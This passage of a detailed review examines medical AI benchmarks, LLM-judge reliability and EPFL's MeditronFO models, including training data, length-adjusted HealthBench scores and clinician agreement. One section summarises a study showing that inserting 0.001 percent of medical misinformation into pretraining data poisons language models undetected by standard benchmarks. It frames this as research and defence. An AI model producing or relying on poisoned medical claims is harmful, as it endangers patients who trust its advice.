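OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the judge. When Fable 5.1's provider refused a request, OpenAI substituted an answer from Opus 5, a weaker model on this test. This may explain why Fable 5.1 scored below the older Fable 5. The leading models are within three points of each other, so their order could easily change with another judge.

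### How MedHELM sorts medical work

Bedi, Cui and colleagues started from the jobs that people do in a hospital. They drafted a list of 98 tasks in 21 groups under five headings, then asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to place each group under a heading. The clinicians' choices matched the draft 96.7 percent of the time. The clinicians also rated the list's coverage of medical work 4.21 out of 5 and sent 107 comments, and the researchers then expanded the list to 121 tasks in 22 groups. The high match shows that the headings are clear to clinicians, but it isn't evidence that the list reflects how much time each job takes or how much harm a mistake would do.

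To cover the 22 groups, the researchers then took 19 existing tests, made five more by reworking datasets, and created 13 new ones, 12 of them from real patient records. The hospital records came partly from Stanford and partly from MIMIC, the archive that supplied the abdominal pain cases. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 took all 37 tests. The table shows the range of their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

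| Kind of work | Example | Tests | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Sorting patients' messages | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical notes | Writing up a visit | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research | Analysing trial data | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | Listing possible diagnoses | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration and workflow | Assigning billing codes | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

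DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall, and each won 66 percent of its comparisons with the other models.

### Near-perfect on exams, weaker at work

Bedi, Cui and colleagues contrast these results with accuracy of about 99 percent on exams like MedQA. There is a gap, but it is smaller than it would be at 99 percent. That figure comes from a public leaderboard, and the best model in September 2026 got only 94.7 percent on MedQA. In MedHELM's own results, o3-mini had the highest MedQA score, 0.92, and averaged 0.77 on clinical decision support. Four of the twelve tests in that category, including MedQA, are themselves sets of exam questions, and without them o3-mini's average is about 0.74.

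Several of the other tests use messier material than exam questions do. In one, the model calculates a medical score or dose from a patient's note, and no model got above 0.35. Writing queries to look up facts in a hospital database was even harder. By contrast, nearly all the models were almost perfect at pulling specific information out of a note.

The weak result for administration depends heavily on one test, in which the model assigns billing diagnosis codes from a hospital note. No model scored above 0.35 on it, while most scored about 0.9 on one of the referral tests. Leaving out the billing test would raise o3-mini's administrative average from 0.61 to about 0.70. The categories also aren't on the same scale, because scores for notes and patient messages come mostly from LLM judges, which gave nearly every answer close to full marks for clarity, while decision support and administration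 mostly require an exact answer. A score of 0.85 for notes and 0.63 for administration therefore doesn't mean the models are that much better at writing notes.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found a much wider gap with their test, BRIDGE, which uses text from patient records, case reports and consultations. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical exams but the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8 percent.

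For free-text answers, MedHELM uses a jury of three models, which rate accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5. Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the same answers. On a scale where 1 means identical ratings, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. An older program that only compares an answer's wording with a reference answer reached 0.44. The jury's lead of 0.04 over the clinicians could easily be chance on 56 answers, though Bedi, Cui and colleagues say the jury beat the clinicians. They acknowledge that they checked the jury on only two of the 13 free-text tests.

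### What a benchmark has to prove

In a 2025 position paper, Alaa and colleagues borrowed a standard from psychological testing called construct validity, which requires evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a new anxiety questionnaire should give higher scores to people whom a psychiatrist has diagnosed with anxiety, and its scores should not merely reflect how well people read. Alaa and colleagues argued that designers of medical benchmarks should also check their benchmarks against real clinical data, instead of assuming that exam questions measure medical skill.

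One such check is to compare groups whose ability is already known. According to OpenAI figures listed by Inspect Evals, doctors who answered HealthBench conversations without AI scored 13 percent, while GPT-3.5, an outdated model, scored 16 percent. The doctors probably scored lower because they write short replies, which meet few of the criteria that reward completeness, rather than because they give worse medical advice. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in HealthBench Professional by adjusting for length, and doctors did much better there.

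Bedi, Cui and colleagues make the related criticism that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive and cautious answers, which may suit a public advice line but not a doctor who wants a quick answer from an assistant. Shah nevertheless told Fierce Healthcare (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*) that physician-written criteria were "a very good way" to grade replies, and that HealthBench and MedHELM complemented each other because HealthBench covers situations outside hospitals. Such situations are common, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

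### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested rubrics by planting mistakes in answers. They had o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions. Another model, which couldn't see the rubric, then added one medical error to each answer, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a missed drug interaction, and left the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, looked at a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80 percent of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

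The judge then scored both versions, and the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues report how often the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. This score would be 1 if the rubric always caught the error and 0.5 if it never did. HealthBench got 0.599, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question, compared with about eleven in the HealthBench sample, so the wording of its rubrics covers fewer facts.

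Dose errors were among the errors detected least often, although the reviewers agreed unanimously that they mattered. They were missed because a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol" is met whether the reply says 500 milligrams or 50,000. A doctor can write a criterion for an expected mistake, such as sending a patient with chest pain home, but can't list every wrong dose in advance.

When criteria are broad, a judge only has to decide whether a reply is correct overall and can miss details. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a reply earned full marks for being "factually correct and safe". It advised a patient whose blood pressure was 142/89 to adopt healthier habits to prevent "progression to hypertension". American and European guidelines already count that reading as hypertension if repeat measurements confirm it.

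Planted errors differ from the mistakes that models make on their own, and nobody had checked that o3's original answers were free of errors. The experiment also doesn't show that HealthBench ranks models wrongly, since better models may make fewer errors of every kind. But two replies can get the same score even when one contains a dangerous mistake that the other doesn't. Farrow and colleagues looked up each claim on the web for 380 tied pairs. This caught about 78 percent of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55 percent of the original answers.

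The weakness grows when developers train models to score well on rubrics, as some now do. Farrow and colleagues cite work in which such training made answers more complete but less factual.

### Whose standards, and where

OpenAI recruited the doctors, wrote the scoring program, supplied the judge and sells several of the models that score highest. *EvidenceAgentBench* lists among the known biases of LLM judges that they tend to prefer their own answers and longer ones. OpenAI's main defence is that anyone can download the HealthBench conversations and criteria and run them with another company's judge. When Farrow and colleagues regraded their pairs with a Google model and a Chinese one, ties were still the most common outcome, so the missed errors were not unique to OpenAI's judge.

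The point values are harder to defend. *GAPS* (2025) objects that individual doctors set them by hand, with no stated link to the strength of the medical evidence. The haemophilia rubric does not explain why a specific dose is worth eight points and fluids seven. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI added several rounds of review by doctors, which should remove odd judgements, but the values still rest on opinion.

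Warner and colleagues point out that other researchers can't repeat much of MedHELM, because 14 of its 37 tests are private. Bedi, Cui and colleagues reply that privacy rules require this and that it keeps the questions out of models' training data. Researchers can send them a model to run on the private tests.

Most medical benchmarks come from rich countries, and MedHELM relies on records from Stanford and Boston. HealthBench is better, with doctors from 60 countries and a large share of conversations on global health. Still, 262 doctors are a thin sample of how medicine works in 60 countries, and the counts don't show how many came from poor ones. *MeditronFO* also lists low-resource settings among those that existing benchmarks neglect.

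### A single reply, and the missing link to patients

Both projects mostly grade a single response from a single run. HealthBench rewards a model for asking a good question but never gives it the patient's reply, so it can't measure the loss of information that the Oxford study found over a conversation. The same model may also respond differently the next time. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench scores drop by about a third when researchers count a model's worst responses instead of its average.

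There is little evidence that a higher score on either test leads to better care. Penda Health's clinics in Kenya used GPT-4o, which scored 32 percent on HealthBench, yet doctors judged most of its red alerts safe and appropriate. A model with a low score can evidently still give good advice in a narrow, well-designed role. Bean and colleagues found that MedQA scores didn't predict which medical scenarios people would struggle with, but they didn't run the same comparison for HealthBench.

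Bedi, Cui and colleagues say they wanted to compare models with one another first, as a foundation for later studies of models working alongside clinicians. Such a study could randomly assign doctors to models with very different scores and follow the doctors' patients. If the study was large enough to detect a real effect and the patients did equally well, the difference in scores would mean little for care.

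## MeditronFO, the 2026 successor to MEDITRON

EPFL's researchers changed MEDITRON's training method twice after 2023. Llama-3-Meditron, from 2024, kept the continued pretraining and followed it with a larger and more varied round of fine-tuning. MeditronFO (FO stands for "fully open"), released in May 2026, has no continued pretraining. Its developers fine-tuned several existing models on about 534,000 question-answer pairs and published all the pairs.

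### Llama-3-Meditron

*Llama-3-Meditron* (2024) describes two models made from Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For continued pretraining, the team took only stronger kinds of evidence from PubMed Central, such as meta-analyses, randomised trials and practice guidelines, and left out animal studies. Doctors from Lausanne's university hospital checked the selection. In 2023 the team had tried a less strict approach, weighting papers by quality, but dropped it. They also added about 34 million tokens of medical textbooks and the existing collection of 46,000 guideline documents.

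The fine-tuning used 607,000 examples, including 397,000 exam questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. (The paper gives their share as 62 percent, but its counts work out to 65 percent.) Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for the answers with the help of web search. Another 86,000 examples were conversations built from hospital discharge summaries, in which the assistant suggests a test and the user reports the result. A further 24,000 required the model to produce questions that would help a doctor decide between several diagnoses. The team also included 52,000 general instructions as replay data.

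The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.5 | 60.0 | 74.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3-Meditron 8B | 57.8 | 63.0 | 76.8 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3-Meditron 70B | 70.1 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 77.3 |

The larger model gained four points (20 questions) on PubMedQA but almost nothing on MedMCQA, which has more than eight times as many questions as PubMedQA. The paper presents the model as better than Med-PaLM 2, but uses a MedQA score of 79.7 percent for Google's model, whose best published score was 86.5 percent.

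In the paper's summary table, continued pretraining alone gives an average gain of 1.65 points over the base models, and continued pretraining plus instruction tuning (fine-tuning on questions and requests of many kinds) gives 5.87. This ranking agrees with the earlier evidence on MEDITRON, but the exact figures are hard to trace. The three models that appear to have had only continued pretraining gained 4.4, 1.8 and 2.2 points by the paper's own scores, an average of 2.8. The table also has no column for medical fine-tuning without medical pretraining, so it doesn't show whether the pretraining was needed.

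The team also built a diagnosis procedure called MediTree, which is similar to self-consistency voting. The model first asks the patient about the symptoms, then proposes a diagnosis eight times with a lot of randomness. The program measures how scattered the proposals are by their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of proposals naming each disease. If six of the eight name pancreatitis and two name gallstones, H is 0.81. If all eight differ, H is 3. If H exceeds a set threshold, the program discards the proposals and tries again with a modified prompt. The procedure doesn't detect a mistake that the model repeats all eight times, because the entropy is then zero. The paper states that the small model with MediTree beats MEDITRON-70B but lists no score under the name MediTree.

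The EPFL laboratory behind these models acknowledged on the information page for the smaller one, EPFLiGHT's *Meditron3-8B*, that "Medicine is not multiple choice". It pointed clinicians to MOOVE, a platform where they could judge the answers themselves, and MOOVE became central to the next version.

### The case for publishing the data

*Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin et al., 2026) describes MeditronFO as the first medical model family whose whole development is open to inspection. The lead developer, Xavier Theimer-Lienhard, told EPFL that "we would never trust a clinician whose training can't be verified". The comparison is loose, since medical boards check a doctor's degree and supervised practice rather than everything the doctor has read.

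Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm a small amount of false medical text can do in a language model's training data. A summary on PSNet, a US government site about patient safety, describes the study under the title *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The researchers inserted misinformation written by a language model into the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for pretraining. TechSpot names general medicine and neurosurgery among the fields they targeted. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training data made the resulting models significantly more likely to produce harmful medical content.

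That is one token in 100,000. In the corpus that trained MEDITRON in 2023, it would come to about 467,000 tokens, or some 56 research papers of average length among nearly five million. (The same share might do more or less harm in a different kind of training.)

The standard medical benchmarks did not reveal which models the researchers had poisoned, and Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* also reports that the corrupted models still did well on the usual tests. A model can learn a false claim about one drug or operation without losing marks, because the few thousand exam questions may never cover it. The researchers' remedy was a program that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content.

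The study makes a good case against relying on benchmarks to find bad training data, but a weaker one for openness, because the Pile was itself public. Publishing a corpus lets people search it before or after something goes wrong, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will.

MeditronFO is also not fully open itself. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote all the answers in MeditronFO's training set, and OpenAI has not published what it trained that model on. The MeditronFO researchers argue that hidden training data can shape a base model's clinical knowledge and biases. If so, it can also shape the answers that such a model writes for others to learn from. The researchers list training without this kind of outside teacher as future work.

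### Building 534,000 examples

The paper has been revised since May, with a smaller corpus, different judges and new scores. The figures below come from the revised version unless otherwise stated.

| Part of the training set | Where the questions come from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Curated questions | Public sets, including the training parts of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA | 195,538 |
| Synthetic exam questions | Written by gpt-oss-120b after five sample questions | 184,540 |
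| Guideline questions | Written by gpt-oss-120b from 14,192 guideline documents | 129,767 |
| Synthetic cases | Written by gpt-oss-120b after five cases by clinicians | 24,043 |

A language model therefore wrote almost two thirds of the questions. For the guideline questions, the program gives gpt-oss-120b one complete document and prompts it to write ten multiple-choice cases based strictly on that document, with wrong options that represent common clinical mistakes. For the synthetic cases, the program gives the model five open-ended cases that clinicians wrote for MOOVE and prompts it to write a new one.

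Four doctors with experience in Europe, the United States and several African countries reviewed the instructions and a few samples from each. They had the researchers change the rules about "outdated" treatments, because a treatment that American hospitals have abandoned may still be standard care where resources are scarce. They also asked the researchers to make timelines and locations in the cases clearer and to remove poor sources such as WikiDoc, the volunteer encyclopaedia that supplied most of the 2023 guideline collection.

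That removal cut the guideline count from 46,469 in the May version to 14,192. About half of the remaining documents (7,216) are pages from Drugs.com. The World Health Organization and the Red Cross together contribute 272, or just under 2 percent. EPFL released the generated questions, the list of sources and the program that collects the guidelines, but not the guideline texts, so anyone who wants to check a question against its guideline has to fetch the text first.

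The researchers found that the public sets had too little on emergencies, children, old people and places with few resources, and they wanted the synthetic questions to fill those gaps. In the May version, the synthetic cases raised the share set in emergency care from 15.0 to 38.7 percent. But among the synthetic exam questions, the share about working-age and middle-aged adults rose from 35.8 to 84.6 percent, contrary to the aim of covering more children and old people.

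The program had gpt-oss-120b answer each multiple-choice question with reasoning, up to eight times, and kept the first reply that matched the labelled answer. If none of the eight matched, it deleted the question. This removed 41,984 examples, about 8 percent of the multiple-choice questions.

The filter is loose. A model that guessed at random among four options would reach the right letter at least once in eight tries 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), so a kept example has the right letter but may have poor reasoning. For synthetic questions, gpt-oss-120b also supplied the label, so agreement shows only that the model is consistent. For 6.6 percent of the human-labelled questions, every recorded answer chose the same wrong letter. Some of those labels are probably mistakes, but others must belong to hard questions that gpt-oss-120b reliably gets wrong, and the filter removed these from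 MeditronFO's training data.

Before this step, the researchers removed training examples that overlapped with test questions. A program flagged any example that shared a run of eight tokens with a test question, aligned the two texts, and deleted the example if at most half of the text differed. This removed 4,197 of about 600,000 examples, nearly all from the public sets, including 2,892 matches with MedMCQA and 1,000 with PubMedQA. The program could still miss a thoroughly reworded question. The check also covers only the medical examples, and the test questions may have appeared in a base model's own pretraining data.

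### One clinician and 60 items

A clinician read 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected ten, or 16.7 percent (95 percent interval, 9 to 28 percent). Six of the 60 contained a factual error, four an unsafe recommendation, and ten an ambiguous question, with some items having more than one fault.

Nobody has repeated this check by hand on the final corpus. Instead, the researchers had two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, screen 200 examples from each of the corpus's four parts. Weighted by the size of each part, the share flagged was 12.2 percent for Gemini and 9.7 percent for Gemma. At those rates, the whole corpus would contain between 52,000 and 65,000 doubtful examples.

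The true number could be above or below that range. Of the clinician's 60 items, Gemini flagged nine of the ten that the clinician had rejected, but also 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. When Gemini and Gemma had to name the kind of fault, each found only three of the six factual errors. In the synthetic cases, Gemini flagged factual errors in 26 percent of its sample and Gemma in 8 percent. These cases have no labelled answer, so they never went through the eight-try filter.

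These errors could be counted because the corpus is open, whereas nobody outside Google can make the same estimate for MedGemma.

### Exam scores and lost abilities

The researchers trained five fully open models: the 70- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, a Swiss model from EPFL and ETH Zurich; the 32-billion version of OLMo-2, from the American institute Ai2; and the 22- and 9-billion versions of EuroLLM, from a European project. They also trained Gemma 3, the open-weight model that Google used to make MedGemma. Training Apertus-70B took 199 GPU-hours, compared with about 42,500 for MEDITRON-70B, though on newer, faster processors.

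The first two score columns in the table average results on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, MedXpertQA and HealthBench, a conversation test. The exam columns leave out HealthBench. IFEval uses 541 requests to test whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. All scores are percentages, measured before and after training.

| Model | Five tests, before | After | Four exam sets, before | After | IFEval, before | After |
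|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 48.35 | 54.56 | 50.6 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 42.9 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 46.96 | 53.91 | 52.1 | 57.0 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 50.40 | 51.23 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 71.2 | 65.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 42.39 | 48.26 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 70.1 | 38.6 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 39.38 | 42.32 | 44.6 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.02 | 58.65 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 74.7 | 54.7 |
| MedGemma 27B (Google) | – | 63.75 | – | 66.0 | – | 73.4 |

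Apertus-70B showed the clearest improvement on exams. Its MedQA score rose from 61.9 to 71.1 percent with a single answer per question, about what MEDITRON-70B reached in 2023 with a vote over five answers. OLMo-2's exam gain shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.7 if the marking program accepts answers in any readable form, because the original OLMo-2 often did not give its answer letter in the expected format. Jeong and colleagues had found the same effect in older medical models. The two EuroLLM models and Gemma 3 show no clear gain on exams.

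Gemma 3 allows the fairest comparison between the open recipe and an undisclosed one. From the same starting point, Google's medical training added 7.3 points on the exam sets, while the MeditronFO training added 0.6. Google's model also kept its ability to follow instructions, but Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO lost 20 points on IFEval.

Four of the six models lost between 17 and 32 points on that test. Some forgetting is expected because the MeditronFO corpus, unlike the training sets of both earlier versions, contains no replay data. The style of the teacher's answers also contributed. Apertus-70B recovered about a third of its loss when it was trained on answers to the same questions from a different model, Qwen3.8-27B. This kind of weakness matters in a hospital, where software may need a reply in a fixed format. It had already kept MEDITRON-70B out of the interactive test on abdominal pain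 patients.

The published gains differ between sources. The launch page, EPFL's *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), lists a gain of 6.6 points for Apertus-70B. EPFL's news article describes this as an improvement on medical exams, but the average included HealthBench. The revised figures are 6.2 points on all five tests and 5.3 on the exams. For Apertus-8B, the launch page lists a gain of 12.8 points, since revised to 5.9. Most of that difference comes from the original model's PubMedQA score, which was 37.6 percent in May and 74.3 percent in the revision. The May score was barely above chance on a test with three possible answers and should have raised suspicion, as similar scores did with Llama 2 and BioMistral.

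### What the synthetic questions added

The researchers also trained both Apertus models with one part of the corpus removed at a time. Removing the curated questions, which mostly come from real exam material, lowered Apertus-70B's score by 3.4 points on the exam sets and 3.0 on HealthBench. Removing the guideline questions lowered its exam score by 0.7 points, about the difference between two identical training runs, and did not lower its HealthBench score. Apertus-8B did slightly better on the exams without the guideline questions.

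The 2023 trial of training mixtures did not isolate the effect of the guidelines. The MeditronFO experiment is the first to test it directly, and it found no effect. The tests may have missed one, since few of their questions check whether advice agrees with a particular country's guideline. Another possible reason is that half of the documents are drug information pages.

Apertus-70B averaged 1.8 points lower on exams when trained on the curated questions alone than when trained on the full corpus, and its HealthBench score was almost the same (49.1 against 49.3). The 338,000 synthetic questions therefore seem to have brought only a small gain on exams, and even that is uncertain because training without them took less than a quarter as many steps.

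### Longer answers and the HealthBench gains

All six models scored higher on HealthBench after the training, but they also wrote longer answers, which tend to meet more of the benchmark's criteria. Apertus-8B's average answer grew from 1,644 characters to 5,023.

OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench Professional corrects for this. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system tuned for that test, traces the correction to an appendix of OpenAI's paper, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) writes it as a formula:

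adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

Here s is the ordinary score on a scale from 0 to 1, ℓ is the length of the answer in characters, and c is 0.0000294. Each 500 characters above 2,000 lowers the score by 1.47 percentage points, and answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. Apertus-70B-MeditronFO averaged 5,061 characters, so its score drops 9.0 points, from 49.3 to 40.3. The original Apertus-70B averaged 3,250 characters and drops from 39.4 to 35.7. The adjustment reduces the gain from training from 10.0 points to 4.6.

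| Model | HealthBench gain, unadjusted | Gain after length adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 15.0 | 9.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 3.5 | −3.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 16.1 | 6.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8 | −1.4 |

Four models keep about half of their gain, and the other two end up worse than before. The adjustment also reverses the team's launch claim in May that Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO beat MedGemma on HealthBench by 58.0 to 55.9. With the new judge the lead is 1.4 points, and after the adjustment MedGemma leads by 2.2.

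The value of c is a convention, and the results depend heavily on it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses a much larger value, 0.0000784, for HealthBench Hard. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues use the smaller value there too, which leaves Apertus-70B with a gain of 6.0 points. With the larger value, the same arithmetic would give the trained model a score of about 0.7 and the original about 1.4, so the gain would disappear.

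Shorter answers aren't always better. In the 525 examples that *MDIA* examined, replies under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they dropped required content. Replies of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 0.71. A fixed penalty per character treats a dose or a warning sign the same as padding. It would be fairer to train the models on answers of controlled length, which the MeditronFO researchers recommend for future work.

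The choice of judge matters at least as much. The model's information page, EPFLiGHT's *Apertus-70B-MeditronFO*, gives a score of 40.1 on HealthBench Hard, while the revised paper gives 22.1, after the team changed judges. The new judge, Gemma-4-31B, still scores gpt-oss-120b 11.6 points higher on that subset than OpenAI's judge did, so the researchers warn against comparing their scores with anyone else's.

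### MOOVE and AutoMOOVE

MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is a platform where clinicians around the world write cases, read two models' answers to the same case without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one or call them equal. They also compare the answers on five criteria: clinical soundness, safety, fit with the setting, appropriate confidence, and clarity and completeness.

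This takes a lot of unpaid work, so the researchers built AutoMOOVE, which uses a language model as the judge. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and the program counts a tie if the verdict changes with the order. A model's win rate is its share of wins plus half its share of ties. For example, Apertus-70B-MeditronFO won 442 comparisons against the original Apertus-70B, tied 35 and lost 39, for a win rate of (442 + 17.5) / 516, or 89.1 percent.

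To check the judges, the researchers compared them with clinicians on 576 pairs where every clinician had given the same verdict. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemma-4-31B agreed with the clinicians on 76.4 percent of the pairs, compared with about 43 percent expected by chance. This gives a κ of (0.764 − 0.434) / 0.566, or 0.58, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

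The 576 pairs are the easy ones, and they make up less than half of the 1,325 that at least two clinicians had reviewed. On the full set, the judge's agreement with the majority of clinicians falls to 0.36. A single clinician's agreement with the majority of the others is 0.31, and two clinicians reading the same pair agree at only 0.22. The judge therefore predicts clinicians' preferences about as well as another clinician would, and neither does it very well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, agreed with the unanimous clinicians less often than any of the open-weight judges did.

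Only three of the 1,325 pairs include an answer from a MeditronFO model. The researchers say they validated the judge on other models' answers, but this check would not show whether a language model rates MeditronFO's long replies higher than a doctor would.

The results depend on the judge. The launch page reports that every MeditronFO model was preferred to its original. In the revised paper, all three judges preferred the MeditronFO version for four of the six models. The MeditronFO version of EuroLLM-9B has a win rate of 34, 50 or 71 percent, depending on the judge. Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO beats MedGemma in 53 to 59 percent of comparisons, although it trails MedGemma by nine points on MedQA and ten on MedMCQA. Those two models write answers of about equal length, but for some of the others, length explains part of the preference. Apertus-8B-MeditronFO won 75 percent of all its comparisons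 under Gemma-4-31B, but only 60 percent of the 42 in which its answer was about as long as the original's.

### Agreement about safety

Clinicians agreed least about safety, the most important criterion. Between pairs of clinicians, κ was 0.31 for safety, compared with 0.51 for clinical soundness and 0.62 for fit with the setting. The judge's agreement with the clinicians on safety was also about 0.31 at its highest, and 0.20 when the researchers compared it with each clinician's review separately.

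Part of the explanation is probably the way κ corrects for chance agreement. Most pairs of answers from good models are about equally safe, so clinicians will often choose "equal", which makes chance agreement high. Suppose two clinicians each call 80 percent of pairs equal and split the other 20 percent evenly between the two answers. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66 percent. If they agree on 76.5 percent, κ is only 0.31. If their verdicts were spread evenly over the three choices, the same 76.5 percent would give a κ of 0.65. The win rates are consistent with this, since the judge gave the four models that gained most clearly their smallest advantage on safety.

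The rest is probably real disagreement. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on details that a written case may leave out. For example, sending a feverish child home with tablets and a list of warning signs can be reasonable if a hospital is nearby, but reckless if the nearest one is a day's walk away. Doctors may also disagree about whether an answer that omits a rare complication is unsafe or merely incomplete.

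There is no way to show that a model judge measures safety well when the people it should match agree so little. Gemma-4-31B gave Apertus-70B-MeditronFO a 75 percent win rate on safety against the original model, which is therefore weak evidence that patients would be safer with the new model's advice. Better evidence would come from clinicians identifying specific harmful statements, or from patient outcomes.

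EPFL's laboratory still says the models are suitable only for research. Hartley's team is preparing a multi-year project called MED.USE, with trials at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania. The trials will record whether clinicians follow or reject a model's recommendations, and how those decisions affect their patients.
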